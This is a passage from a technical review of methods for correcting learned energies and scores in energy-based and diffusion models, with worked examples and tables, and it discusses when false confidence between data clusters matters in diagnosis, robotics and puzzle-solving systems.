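A large weight scores well on the first row and badly on the others. These labels are available only because the benchmark's densities are known. Park and Matsumoto recommend a weight of zero when the data has one cluster per class or when nobody expects queries in a gap.

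## Can the learned density itself be corrected?

Valley regularisation flattens the class posterior in the gap without making the densities there correct. Correcting the energies instead would let Bayes' rule give the right posterior, but they would have to be very accurate. At the midpoint of the five-dimensional benchmark that Park and Matsumoto use, the probability of class 1 stays within 0.1 of the correct one third only if its energy is right to within about 0.4 units, which is less than 1 per cent of the true barrier of 62 units. If a fix raised the learned barrier from 13 units to 50 and the other classes' energies were exact, samples would almost never reach the midpoint, but class 1 would still have a probability above 99.99 per cent there.

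The available fixes address easier problems. Some correct the relative mass of the modes, some sharpen an over-smooth score, and some change only the sampler.

### Classifying samples by noise level

Score matching never compares a network's energies across noise levels, so the mode weights can be right at high noise and wrong at low noise. OuYang and colleagues add this comparison with a loss called DiffCLF, short for diffusive classification. Each training step draws N noise levels at random and a noisy sample yᵢ from each. The energies then have to identify the level that produced each sample:

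L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ pᵢ(yᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(yᵢ) ], with pⱼ(y) = exp(Fⱼ − E(y, σⱼ))

Fⱼ is a learned offset for level j. The fraction is the model's probability that yᵢ came from level i.

This probability depends on the mode weights even at the centre of a mode. Suppose clean samples from the two Gaussians at −5 and 5 are compared with samples that have added noise of standard deviation 10. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, a point at −5 has a 75 per cent chance of being clean. With the weights reversed, the chance is 90 per cent, although the clean score at −5 is zero in both cases. The noise has to be strong enough to mix the modes, so that the noisy density at −5 depends on both weights while the clean density there depends on only one. OuYang and colleagues prove that when two noise levels are very close, their loss reduces to matching the derivative of the log density with respect to the noise level,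 which is also insensitive to the mode weights at low noise.

The loss alone can't determine the density. Multiplying the densities of all levels by the same function c(y) leaves every fraction unchanged, so a model could place the same false peak anywhere at every level without changing the loss. Score matching prevents this, because a varying c(y) would change the slopes. With both losses, the true densities are the only minimum.

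In their main test, OuYang and colleagues trained diffusion models on mixtures of 40 Gaussians, using equal computation for each method. They also tried a loss on the noise-level derivative, the main ingredient of dual score matching. Lower values are better throughout the table. Sample error is a distance between generated and true samples, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Classification loss, 8 dimensions | Classification loss, 128 dimensions | Sample error, 8 dimensions | Sample error, 128 dimensions |
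|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score matching | 9.2 | 383.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| With noise-derivative loss | 6.8 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 5.2 |
| With DiffCLF | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

DiffCLF trains directly on the classification loss, so other measurements are more convincing evidence for it. In a related 128-dimensional test, only DiffCLF's log densities agreed closely with the exact ones at every noise level. In a calculation of the energy needed to move a small molecule from vacuum into a solvent, adding DiffCLF changed the estimate from 27.30 to 29.02, closer to the reference value of 29.43. OuYang and colleagues describe sample quality as comparable for all the objectives, but their table shows much worse samples with the noise-derivative loss, and somewhat worse ones with DiffCLF than with score matching alone in 128 dimensions.

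The extra computation is modest. Comparing two levels adds one network evaluation to the two that score matching needs, and comparing N levels adds N − 1. OuYang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small, and they leave image models to future work.

DiffCLF places noisy samples in the gap between modes, but it detects only large errors there. For class 1 in the three-class example, with one clean level and one at σ = 1, the noisy density near the origin is 0.004. If the clean density there wrongly rose to 0.13, the model would give noisy samples in that region a 97 per cent probability of being clean, and training would correct the error. The dent at the origin raises the clean density to only 3 × 10⁻⁷. The model would still identify the noisy samples with more than 99.99 per cent confidence, and the loss would rise by less than a millionth. DiffCLF can therefore remove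 a bridge that produces visible samples but leave one that determines the class posterior.

### Matching two derivatives

Dual score matching, which Guth and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the energy's slope in two directions at once. One is the ordinary score. The other is the rate at which the energy at a fixed point changes as the noise increases. For a clean point in d dimensions with noise σz added, the target for the derivative with respect to σ² is

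(d − ‖z‖²) / (2σ²)

As in denoising score matching, the target is right only on average.

Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* how this also yields the normalising constant. Adding noise moves probability around without changing its total, so a model with both derivatives right has the same unknown constant at every noise level. At very high noise the distribution is almost exactly a known Gaussian, so we can determine the constant there and subtract it at every noise level.

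Doing this separately for each class in a conditional model would set the energy offsets between classes, which Park and Matsumoto leave to the classification loss. DiffCLF could do the same with a known Gaussian as its noisiest level. OuYang and colleagues allow for known endpoints, but they don't need the constant for their applications, which compare energies within one distribution.

Zilberstein and colleagues extended the method to noise that differs between parts of an image. They hid a square of unknown size under noise of unknown strength, then estimated the size and strength by choosing the values that gave the observed image the highest density. The estimates were accurate, and the same energy model failed at the task when trained without the second derivative. This is good evidence that the method makes energies comparable across noise levels.

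The evidence on mode weights is mixed. Neither derivative alone is enough to recover the weights of well-separated modes, but together they can link the modes through high noise levels. This would explain why dual score matching reached near-exact likelihoods in the test with 100 digit images, despite the poor results in the table above. The tests used different data and implementations, so they don't settle how reliable the method is.

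Dual score matching is slower to train because computing an energy model's score requires differentiating the network, and training requires differentiating that result again. Like the other methods, it gets almost no training signal from the gap at the lowest noise level.

### Two older routes to the right mass

Energy discrepancy, which Schröder and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the network no separate energy for each noise level. The network learns only the clean energy, and the loss calculates what blurring would do to it. For a data distribution p and a model q, the loss exceeds its minimum by

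KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_σ ‖ q_σ)

where the subscript marks a distribution after blurring with noise of size σ. The normalising constant is the same in both terms and cancels.

The noise size σ determines how much of the error the loss detects. For the two Gaussians at −5 and 5 with swapped weights, σ = 10 reduces the KL divergence from 0.83 to about 0.15, so the loss detects most of the error. With σ = 1, the modes stay separate, so the two terms of the loss almost cancel.

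In practice, training perturbs each data point, perturbs the result several more times, and compares the energies, without sampling chains or scores. Schröder and colleagues learned low-dimensional densities faster and more accurately this way than with score matching or short-chain likelihood training. Images were harder because nearly every perturbed image is obviously noise, so the network learns little about the differences between real images. Schröder and colleagues therefore used the energy model on the compressed variables of another generative model. In the gap, the loss can't exceed the plain KL divergence, which is only 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the dent.

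Diffusion-assisted training, by Zhang, Tan and Ou, keeps maximum likelihood and repairs its sampling chains. It learns a joint energy over the observation and the noise level, and each persistent chain alternates between updating the two. A chain stuck in one mode can move to a high noise level, cross to another mode and return to low noise, so the negative samples reflect the model's true mode weights. In the tests described earlier, the method produced stable long chains, realistic samples from noise and better-aligned energies. OuYang and colleagues object that such methods still depend on computationally intensive sampling loops. The chains also bypass the gap between modes at low noise, so training does not push the model to correct a faint bridge there.

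### Making the score steeper

Fixes for over-smoothing change the score's shape between modes. Bhosale and colleagues do this during training with variance-guided score modulation (VSM), which penalises a flat score:

L_VSM = average of 1 / (‖J‖² + c)

J is the matrix of the score's derivatives and c is a small positive constant. The penalty is larger where the score changes more slowly. Its weight grows towards the end of denoising, when the jump between modes should be sharpest.

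The table gives the percentage of invalid samples from a standard diffusion model trained with and without the penalty.

| Data | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Three Gaussians on a line | 0.0052 | 0.0027 |

The headline reduction of "up to ~25%" is in percentage points. On cards, a fall of 20 points removes 90 per cent of the errors, while on chessboards a fall of 15 points removes only 21 per cent. Each image error rate comes from 600 samples, so the difference for digits is 27 invalid images against 21, which could easily be chance. For hands, another comparison in the same paper starts from 11.0 per cent instead of 23.3, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

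The penalty helped least, in relative terms, on the grid of Gaussians, where the true score is known and the diagnosis of over-smoothing is clearest. It lowered the score error there by only 5 per cent and the stray samples by 9 per cent.

The large gains on images may have another cause. Computing J for an image is impractical, so Bhosale and colleagues estimate it from the variance that the network predicts for each denoising step. In their derivation, the slope of the score is roughly a constant minus the reciprocal of this variance, but they then drop the constant. Between modes, the true slope is positive and the variance is unusually large because the next step could lead to either mode. Without the constant, a large variance implies a flat score, so the penalty reduces the variance. On images, it therefore favors confident denoising steps rather than a steeper jump.

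Learning the variance helps even without the penalty. Among 190,000 generated chessboards, the basic model produced 60,842 valid new positions, a model with learned variances produced 69,950, and the model with the penalty produced 77,421. More than half of the improvement came from the learned variances.

The strength of the penalty needs tuning. As Bhosale and colleagues increased it, errors fell, then rose because the penalty began to outweigh the denoising loss. Its timing also matters. A schedule that put little weight on the final steps produced 7.8 per cent invalid digits, compared with 4.5 per cent for the model without a penalty.

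They also combined the penalty with filtering. In each round, they generated 15,000 pictures of cards, removed the invalid ones with their automatic checker, added the rest to the training set and retrained the model. The error rate fell from 8.0 to 1.1 per cent over six rounds, the opposite of what Aithal and colleagues saw when they retrained models on unfiltered samples. The procedure needs a rule that separates valid from invalid samples, because the missing information about the gap comes from the checker.

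### Sharpening after training

*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* leaves the network unchanged and corrects its score during sampling:

new score = score − α × Laplacian of the score

The Laplacian sums the second derivatives in all directions. In one dimension, smoothing turns the score's jump into a gentle S-shaped curve, and subtracting α times the second derivative steepens it again. To first order, this undoes a Gaussian blur of variance 2α. If the learned jump follows tanh(10u), where u is the signed distance from the midpoint, α = 0.01 triples the slope at the midpoint.

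With that strength, the number of stray samples on a line fell from 250 to 28 out of 100,000. On a grid it fell from 1,627 to 365, with a smaller α. For pictures of shapes, the result was less useful:

| Image type | Original score | Sharpened score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shape | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Unknown shape | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Blank | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Valid | 92.1% | 92.0% |

Sharpening removed repeated shapes but produced about as many additional blank pictures, so the share of valid pictures did not improve. The paper therefore calls the method destructive, and unsuitable for tasks such as designing new proteins, where an uncertain region may contain something valuable. Sharpening also needs extra network evaluations, six per corrected step in the image version, which estimates the Laplacian from three random directions.

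The same correction applies to an energy-based model's energy, since the sharpened score is the slope of a new energy E − αΔE, where ΔE is the Laplacian of E. At a rounded crest between two modes, the second derivative along the line between them is negative, so the correction raises the crest. A user could compute the new energy for every class and apply the softmax. But the paper tests only samples, and because the correction uses only the local shape of the energy, it is not guaranteed to restore the 49 missing units in the five-dimensional benchmark.

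Sharpening may also undo useful generalisation. In Chen's experiment with training points on a circle, smoothing correctly filled the gaps between neighbouring points. A correction strong enough to empty those gaps would push samples back towards the training points. The chessboard counts are partly reassuring because the VSM penalty increased the number of valid new positions, but they don't show what happens when valid and invalid gaps are equally hard for the network to distinguish.

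### Changing the sampler

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* presents a method that is meant to remove samples from some gaps between modes but not others. It uses a classifier trained on noisy images. At each step, the classifier finds the most likely class for the current noisy sample, and the sampler adds the gradient of that class's log probability to the score. This pulls the sample towards the mode it is already approaching, whereas ordinary classifier guidance chooses the class in advance and may pull the sample towards a distant mode.

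The choice of classes determines which interpolations guidance removes. In one dataset, each picture contained one to three copies of a single shape, and the classes were the shapes. Dynamic guidance removed 74 per cent of the pictures that mixed shapes, compared with 11 per cent for guidance towards a fixed class. Dynamic guidance had little effect on the score in a direction that only moved a shape. For hands, it removed 45 per cent of the errors, compared with 18 per cent for fixed-class guidance.

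For ImageNet photographs, the paper measured precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and recall (the share of real images that the generated ones cover). Precision rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and recall fell from 0.61 to 0.52. Bhosale and colleagues cite a precision of 0.75 and a recall of only 0.23 as a sign of mode collapse. Those figures were computed with a different feature network, CLIP, and the unguided model's recall was already 0.26 by that measure, so guidance caused little of the low recall.

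The paper gives better evidence of lost variety elsewhere. Applying guidance throughout sampling, rather than only in the middle, cut the first recall measure to 0.33. Some classes also became over-represented because the classifier recognised them more easily. Guidance can therefore remove stray samples while distorting the relative mass of the modes. It adds little to the sampling time, about 8 per cent in one comparison, but requires a classifier that works on noisy images.

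This method could fail on a mode bridge within one class. If the classifier is certain of class 1 at the midpoint, the gradient of its log probability is almost zero, and guidance has no effect. Treating each cluster as a separate class avoids this. The paper did so for its grid of Gaussians, where the method removed about 70 to 76 per cent of the stray samples.

Adding noise is simpler because it requires no classifier. Ashiq and colleagues started samples on the lines between modes with nine deterministic steps left. Samples usually remained stuck if their starting distance from the midpoint was within 15 per cent of the distance between the modes. Adding a few noisy steps freed many of them.

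An explicit energy allows a further correction to the sampler. Zilberstein and colleagues compare the model's density before and after each proposed random move to decide whether to accept it. Eight such corrections per step slightly improved the reconstruction of missing image regions, while eight uncorrected moves made no difference. But this procedure makes the samples follow the model's density more closely, including any false bridge.

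### Reading the posterior at a higher noise level

These experiments measured samples, scores and energies at typical points, but not class posteriors between modes. A user can also estimate those posteriors without correcting the low-noise energy, by evaluating the class energies at a higher noise level, where noised training points reach the gap between modes.

In the three-class example, noise of standard deviation 1 raises each cluster's variance v from 0.16 to 1.16. On the line between class 1's modes, the posterior is

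P(class 1 | (a, −a)) = cosh(4a/v) / (cosh(4a/v) + 2)

The table gives the exact values without noise and at two noise levels.

| a | No noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.99999 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

At (0.2, −0.2), the probability of class 1 falls from 0.97 to 0.38. Both numbers are correct, but under different assumptions about the measurement. The value 0.38 is right if the instrument adds noise of this size, so that the original observation could have been some distance from (0.2, −0.2). If the measurement is precise, using 0.38 discards most of its information.

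The result is similar to allowing for foreign observations, but only near the midpoint. At a = 0.2, the model with a one-in-a-million background gives class 1 a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.38 here. At a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.59. Less noise would preserve more information but provide less training data in the gap. About 0.4 per cent of class 1's noisy points land within 0.5 of the origin at σ = 1, but only about 0.005 per cent do at σ = 0.5.

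Park and Matsumoto did not test this option. Their trained network would need a change first, because their classification loss fixes the offsets between classes only at the lowest noise level. Adding that loss at σ = 1 would fix the offsets there too, much as dynamic guidance trains its classifier on noisy images. Their benchmark's exact posterior at σ = 1 is known, so a direct test would be easy.

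## Does the failure matter outside designed examples?

A false certainty between two clusters does harm only if someone queries the model there and acts on the answer. Park and Matsumoto call such queries routine in Bayesian networks but don't report how often they occur in any real network. They leave medical, financial and genomic networks to future work. The evidence on whether the failure matters in practice is therefore indirect, and comes from an experiment on combined observations, a few real datasets, and systems in robotics and puzzle solving that use energies to make choices.

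### Combining several observations

A doctor usually has more than one test result. If the results are independent given the disease, their likelihoods multiply, so their energies add:

E_total(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = E(x, y₁) + … + E(x, yₙ)

When the energies of separate observations are added, a network trained on single observations can handle any subset of tests, because a missing test drops out of the sum. The errors also add, so an error of 17 energy units in one observation multiplies the odds between two classes by about 24 million, whatever the other observations are.

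The table shows the KL divergence for each of the four training runs in Park and Matsumoto's test with three observations, all placed at their midpoints.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBM | 15.97 | 17.32 | 7.68 | 17.32 | 14.57 |
| Mixture density network | 7.43 | 12.46 | 6.60 | 11.06 | 9.39 |
| Separate classifiers | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
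| With valley regularisation | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

It is easier to see errors adding up across observations in the mixture density network than in the CEBM, whose scores reach the probability floor. The network's mean was 2.5 with one observation. If the errors in its logits double with two observations and triple with three, the means should be about 6.1 and 9.7. The measured means were 5.9 and 9.4. The errors add up because the same network scores every observation and makes the same error each time.

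The separate classifiers avoid the addition because each one takes a whole combination of observations as its input. Their mean score did not rise with the number of observations. But three observations require seven classifiers, one per combination, and ten would require 1,023. The classifiers are also over-confident. Their score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 85 per cent for one class, if the other two share the rest equally. With valley regularisation, the mean score corresponds to about 59 per cent, and the worst run's score to 72 per cent.

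A query with all three observations near their midpoints would almost never arise naturally. In the example, three independent observations of class 1 all fall within 0.5 of the origin with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. A more realistic case is one stray observation among several ordinary ones.

Suppose five blood tests each favour the correct disease by 3 energy units, or odds of 20 to 1. Their combined odds are about 3 million to 1. A sixth reading then falls in a gap, where it should not change the odds, but the model favours the wrong disease by 17 units. The CEBM's mean score of 10.3 for one observation implies a lead of this size if class 1 leads both other classes equally. The combined odds are now 7 to 1 for the wrong disease. This error would not show up in the designed benchmark, because a single observation at the centre of class 0's cluster favours class 0 over class 1 by 49 units,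 which would outweigh it.

Combining observations also makes a query more likely to include such a reading. If one reading in a million is foreign, a query with 100 readings has about a one in ten thousand chance of containing at least one.

Park and Matsumoto argue that adding smooth energies is more robust than multiplying histogram likelihoods, because small errors in the likelihoods grow with each multiplication. They acknowledge that the two operations are mathematically the same, so the advantage can only come from smaller errors in each term. But the energy errors are large in the gap between training modes, and they accumulate in Park and Matsumoto's own results.

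Adding energies can also fail when each energy is correct. In another of their tests, a hidden variable shifted two observations in the same direction, so they were not independent given the class. On queries where the observations pointed to opposite shifts, every method that treated them separately had a KL divergence of about 0.5 to 0.7. A single energy over both observations reduced this to 0.034.

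### The breast cancer data

The best available evidence against a large practical effect comes from the same paper. Park and Matsumoto split the 30 features of a public breast cancer dataset into three groups of ten and treated each group as one observation. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct diagnosis for held-out patients, using each of the seven combinations of groups. The four methods' averages over these combinations differed by less than 0.10. The model representing their full method came within 0.07 of the CEBM.

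They explain that they set the penalty's weight to zero because each diagnosis forms roughly one Gaussian cluster, which leaves no gap for the penalty to correct. But the CEBM is by definition their model with a weight of zero, so the comparison is between two versions of the same method. The remaining difference must come from random variation or from unstated details of training, and the comparison can't show whether the penalty helps or harms on real data.

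The test also uses held-out patients, so even a model with a severe error between clusters would pass. The results do show that an energy model without the penalty can give useful probabilities for ordinary patients, including those with some measurements missing.

In a separate experiment on all 30 features, the energy model had a negative log-likelihood of 0.027, compared with 0.073 for a model with a single Gaussian per diagnosis. Park and Matsumoto attribute this to the non-linear shape of the data. This is compatible with the one-cluster explanation, because a class can be non-Gaussian and still have only one cluster, but they report no clustering test. The evidence for a difference between the models is also weak. Their accuracies of 99.1 and 97.3 per cent fit a test set of 113 patients, which would mean one error for the energy model and three for the single Gaussian. On two smaller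 datasets, of irises and wines, the single Gaussian did slightly better.

The penalty would have been hard to apply here anyway, because extending the published weights to 30 dimensions gives a weight of about 10⁸, which makes training unstable.

Energy models have also been calibrated on larger datasets, but again only where there are data. In *Directly Training Joint Energy-Based Models for Conditional Synthesis and Calibrated Prediction*, Kelly, Zemel and Grathwohl (2021) trained one on photographs of faces labelled with several attributes. Its calibration error was 2.8 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent for an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. They then withheld some combinations of attributes from training and asked the model to generate faces with them. The samples were recognisable but worse. This is a realistic query outside the data, but the gap is between conditions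 rather than observations, and the test measures the quality of the samples, not the model's confidence.

### Choosing actions by lowest energy

Some robots use an energy to decide what to do. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, trained a network on human and scripted demonstrations to give low energy to good actions. At each moment the robot takes its observation o and searches for

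chosen action = the a that minimises E(o, a)

Choosing the action with the lowest energy suits tasks with several good actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a network that predicts the average demonstrated action may steer straight into it, whereas minimising the energy selects one side. In a simulated block-pushing task with camera images as input, the energy model succeeded in every trial, a network trained on squared error in 87 per cent, and a mixture density network in 10 per cent.

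The mode-bridge artifact on its own does little harm in such a system. The search compares different actions under one observation, so the offsets between conditions don't matter. A ridge between two good actions is harmless as long as its energy stays above theirs. In the five-dimensional benchmark, the learned energy at the midpoint is 13 units above the modes, so an exact minimiser would never return it.

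A false minimum deeper than the real ones is dangerous because inference searches for the lowest energy. Such a minimum can be too narrow to show up in samples. For example, Florence and colleagues' two-armed robot has 12 action dimensions. In that many dimensions, a false minimum one tenth as wide as a genuine mode and 2 units deeper holds only about 7 × 10⁻¹² times as much probability as the mode, yet it contains the lowest energy. A practical search would usually miss a minimum that small, but it can also get stuck in a wider, shallower one.

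Training gives some protection because it compares each demonstrated action with counter-examples and raises the counter-examples' energy. As with other contrastive methods, the result depends on where the counter-examples fall. Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, found that the original method's sampler scaled the noise wrongly and so did not follow Langevin dynamics, yet it worked better than the correct version. They got good results by reducing the noise until the counter-examples lay very close to the demonstrated actions. This creates a narrow energy valley around each demonstration but probably leaves the energy of distant actions poorly constrained.

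Ta and colleagues also tried standard remedies, which failed. A penalty that spread probability more evenly over actions did not beat the original method. Keeping old samples in a buffer required a joint model of observations and actions, because different observations can't share a buffer. That model fitted the training data within a few passes but generalised very poorly. They explain that joint training treats every unseen observation as a counter-example, which raises its energy even when the observation is ordinary.

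Singh, Tu and Sindhwani (2023) proved in *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* that the original training objective is in general wrong even with unlimited data. If counter-examples come from a distribution q, the objective makes exp(−E) proportional to p/q instead of the true density p. Suppose demonstrators go left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, while 90 per cent of counter-examples go left and 10 per cent right. Then p/q is 0.89 for left and 2 for right, so the robot prefers the rarer action. It could even prefer an action that almost nobody demonstrated, if counter-examples for that action were rarer still.

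Their correction divides exp(−E) by q inside the loss, which removes the bias. They also train a second model to propose harder counter-examples, since easy ones leave the loss almost flat. With these changes, energy-based policies matched or outperformed diffusion policies at planning paths around obstacles and pushing blocks. This is good evidence that the early instability came largely from the training method, but success at these tasks doesn't show that the energies are right for actions the robot never evaluated.

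Recent systems rely more on the energy's value. *EBT-Policy* (Davies, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scales the approach to a model with about 100 million parameters for real robots, and uses the energy to measure uncertainty and determine how much computation an action needs. *EqC* (2026) treats the change in energy during an action's refinement as a sign of the robot's competence. A false low-energy region would undermine these uses because the robot would appear confident where it had no basis for confidence.

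Other designs limit how far the search can move from the training data. In *JevVLA* (2026), an existing policy proposes actions and the energy is used to choose among them. If the proposals resemble the training data, so do the actions being scored. The same system can also adjust continuous actions by following the energy's gradient, which removes some of that protection. *EnsembleVLA* adds the energies of several different robot policies. Addition may help here because a high energy from one policy can offset a falsely low energy from another, unless all the policies share the same mistake.

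A riskier use is to treat a learned energy as a reward. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes earlier work that estimates an expert's energy by score matching and then trains a policy to minimize that energy. Score matching barely constrains the energy between modes, so this training can push the policy toward points there whose energy is wrongly low.

Researchers have only begun to measure confidence directly in robotics. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, note that a widely used family of policies has no mechanism for quantifying it. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which describes itself as the first study of its kind, found that such models' stated confidence did not match their success rates. Both results suggest that developers should not assume a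 robot's confidence is accurate, though neither concerns a mode bridge.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

The most accurate recent system of this kind, described in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), solves puzzles using small networks trained to assign an energy to an internal state z, given a puzzle x. z starts as random noise, and each step moves it towards lower energy and adds a little fresh noise. The process stops when the slope of the energy is close to zero, and a simple readout then turns z into an answer. If the system makes several attempts, it keeps the answer with the lowest energy.

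| Task | One attempt | Lowest energy of several | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 99.41% | 99.90% (5 attempts) | 83% |
| Placing 10 queens | 99.51% | 99.99% (20 attempts) | 98% |
| Maze-Hard | 87.4% | 88.3% (5 attempts) | 7% |

For Sudoku, choosing among attempts by energy came close to an oracle that knows the correct answer. It also did better than choosing the attempt that had settled most firmly, because some attempts settle at false minima. The smaller gain on mazes could mean that all five attempts usually fail together or that the energy ranks them badly. Part of the maze error comes from the scoring, which counts only one shortest path as correct when there may be several. Counting any shortest path as correct raises the accuracy to 94.1 per cent with one attempt and 94.8 per cent with five.

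Chen and colleagues are concerned that training along a single path leaves the energy elsewhere unsupervised, which also applies to density models. To address this, they run several paths in parallel, usually two, and at each stage train on whichever comes closest to a valid solution. The other paths continue and may be chosen later. For puzzles with several solutions, they can also change the training target to the valid solution nearest to the chosen path.

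The baseline solved 65 per cent of eight-queens puzzles. Parallel paths raised this to 72 per cent and flexible targets to 100 per cent. The share of distinct solutions found in 20 attempts rose from 76 to 98 per cent. Parallel paths made less difference for Sudoku, where the baseline was already at 99.0 per cent with one attempt, and no difference for mazes.

The maze experiments also produced an example of a wrong energy. The total energy is a sum over the squares of the maze, and in an early version the squares on a path contributed negative amounts, so longer detours could have lower energy than the shortest path. Forcing every contribution to be positive discouraged the detours. A developer who didn't know that shorter paths are better would have had trouble spotting the problem from the energies alone.

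In these experiments, Chen and colleagues did not test whether off-data energies are accurate, which is what matters for the mode bridge. They compared energies only at states the model itself reached, and they did not convert energies into probabilities or check their calibration. Training rewards correct answers and does not fit exp(−E) to any density, so an arbitrary state has no true energy to compare with.

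The results are somewhat reassuring about search. If deep false minima were easy to reach, choosing the lowest-energy answer from more attempts would eventually reduce accuracy. On Sudoku, accuracy kept rising, to 99.92 per cent with eight attempts. But eight is a small number, and anyone can catch a wrong Sudoku answer by checking it against the rules, whereas a diagnosis or a robot's next movement can't be checked this way.

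### When to expect the failure

The failure requires a class with several separate clusters, such as a disease that produces either unusually high or unusually low readings. It also requires another class that is about as close to the gap between those clusters as the clusters themselves, or closer. If all the other classes are much farther from the gap, near-certainty in the first class is correct there.

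The clusters must also lie far apart relative to their width. When they overlap, training data cover the space between them and simpler models do well. Park and Matsumoto found that a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training point, beat their model in every dimension they tried when the mode scale was 0.5, slightly more than the cluster width of 0.4.

When the training modes are farther apart, the model's answers in the gap get worse, but natural queries there also become rarer. The queries therefore have to come from outside the training distribution, for example from faulty sensors, new patient groups or automated searches. Ordinary data cleaning can also produce them. Missing measurements are often replaced with their average, and in the three-class example the average of all the data is exactly the origin. A patient with no measurements would then get a confident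 diagnosis of class 1. An energy model for separate observations can instead leave the missing observation out of the sum, which would correctly return the prior.

Finally, the failure matters only if the decision uses the stated confidence. At the origin all three classes are equally likely, so someone who only needs a best guess loses nothing by choosing class 1. But suppose a wrong treatment costs 100 and a further test that settles the diagnosis costs 10. Treating for class 1 immediately has an expected cost of 67, so the test is worthwhile, but a model that is certain of class 1 would skip it. Skipping the test adds an average of 57 to the cost of each query at such a point. Across all queries, the average cost rises by less than 0.0001 if one query in a million falls there, but by 0.57 if one in a hundred does because a data pipeline fills in missing values with averages.
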